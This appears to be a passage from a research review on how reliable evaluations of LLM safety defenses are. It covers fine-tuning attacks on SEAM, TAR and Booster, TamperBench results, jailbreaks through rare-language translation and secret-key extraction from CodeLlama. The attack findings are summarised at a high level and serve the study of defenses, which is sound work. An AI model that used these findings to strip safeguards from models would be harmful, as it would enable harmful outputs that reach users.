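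Wang and colleagues repeated their main experiment 20 times with different seeds. Under the mildest attack, the harmfulness score was 47.3 (standard deviation 6.5) for the undefended model and 2.6 (0.7) for the model defended with SEAM. Under the most intense attack, the scores were 79.5 (0.9) and 0.0 (0.0). One run of each model would have been enough to show the difference under the mildest attack, since the gap is nearly seven times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. If the seeds changed only the attacker's fine-tuning, these standard deviations don't measure how much the results would vary if SEAM were retrained, but that variation would have to be enormous to explain a gap of 45 points.

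Other tests also vary little when repeated. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) contains 155 safety tests for AI agents in 30 categories. Across three runs, the number of successful attacks was identical in 16 categories and varied by one in another 11. If categories vary independently, the overall success rate typically moves by just under 2 percentage points from run to run. The rates for individual categories are much less reliable because each category contains only about five tests, so one extra success can move its rate by about 20 points. *SkillSafetyBench* therefore presents the category results as observed patterns, not precise rankings.

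The objection that researchers worry too much about noise has some merit. If a defense lowers the success rate from 80% to near zero, it clearly had an effect in that test, even without a power calculation. Researchers studying such a defense could reasonably use their compute to run new attacks instead of new seeds.

### Defenses under a common test

Stronger tests have removed several of these large gains. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses against fine-tuning and similar attacks under common rules. For each attack on each model, it tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general-knowledge test by more than 10%. It measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing answers to harmful requests.

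Seven defenses were each applied to three models, using the settings their developers recommended. Four of the defenses left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others badly damaged the abilities of the Llama models without preventing harmful answers. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

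If each score comes from all 313 StrongREJECT requests, prompt noise gives the difference between two scores near 0.85 a standard error of at most about 0.03. Chance could then easily explain a difference of 0.04, and TAR's 0.06 is borderline. But the defended model still gives harmful answers most of the time, so it hardly matters whether the true benefit is 0.00 or 0.06.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a much weaker attack, with little training and mostly harmless data, and tuned two of the defenses against it. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, which would be more than 15 standard errors on 313 requests. Booster's gain was therefore real, but it was limited to the weak attack. Under the full attack, both defenses, tuned or not, left scores of at least 0.82 on every model.

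The same pattern appears across the literature. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other teams attacked the defenses, even the best resisted only several hundred steps. Seed variance explains part of the problem, as the reruns of RepNoise and TAR showed, but it alone is unlikely to produce a tenfold difference in the same direction so often.

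SEAM has a similar weakness, despite its 20 repeats. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that well-known simple attacks raised success rates against models protected by SEAM or TAR from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They trained their own versions of both safeguards, so they didn't test Wang and colleagues' exact models. Their results are consistent with the score of 2.6, which measured resistance to a different attack. But the small standard deviation of that score isn't evidence that the model is safe against other attacks.

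### Chance error against weak testing

For claims that a defense works, weak testing seems to be a larger problem than noise. With 100 prompts, prompt noise usually adds a standard error of 3 to 5 points to each success rate, and retraining adds another 2 or 3, but errors from poor tests can be several times larger. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, rebuilding an attack without its original code lowered success rates by about 20 points on average. For translation into rare languages, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0% with a keyword judge and 2.7% with a language-model judge.

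Small differences in software can have effects of the same size. Evertz and colleagues tested two distributions of the 8-bit version of CodeLlama, a model for writing code. The attacks extracted the secret key in 14% of attempts on one distribution and 63% on the other. With 1,000 attempts, chance can't explain the 49-point gap. If a paper named only the model, readers couldn't tell which result applied to them.

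Shared evaluation rules help, but two research groups could follow the same rules, get the same result and both be wrong. HarmBench found that attack success rates fell as models wrote longer answers, and recommended that everyone use the same answer length. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that this addresses the cause, because adding words to a harmful answer doesn't normally make it harmless. They suspect that the judge makes more mistakes at some lengths than at others.

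Chance error is a bigger concern for claims that one method is slightly better than another. The leads on Llama 2 and Qwen3 in the audit were 8 and 4 points, too small to confirm with 50 requests even with a perfect judge and identical attack budgets. Reviewers could catch many such cases by asking for an interval around the difference, which is easy to calculate. For a defense with a claimed improvement of 40 points, they would learn more by asking for results against a kind of attack that its developers had not tried.
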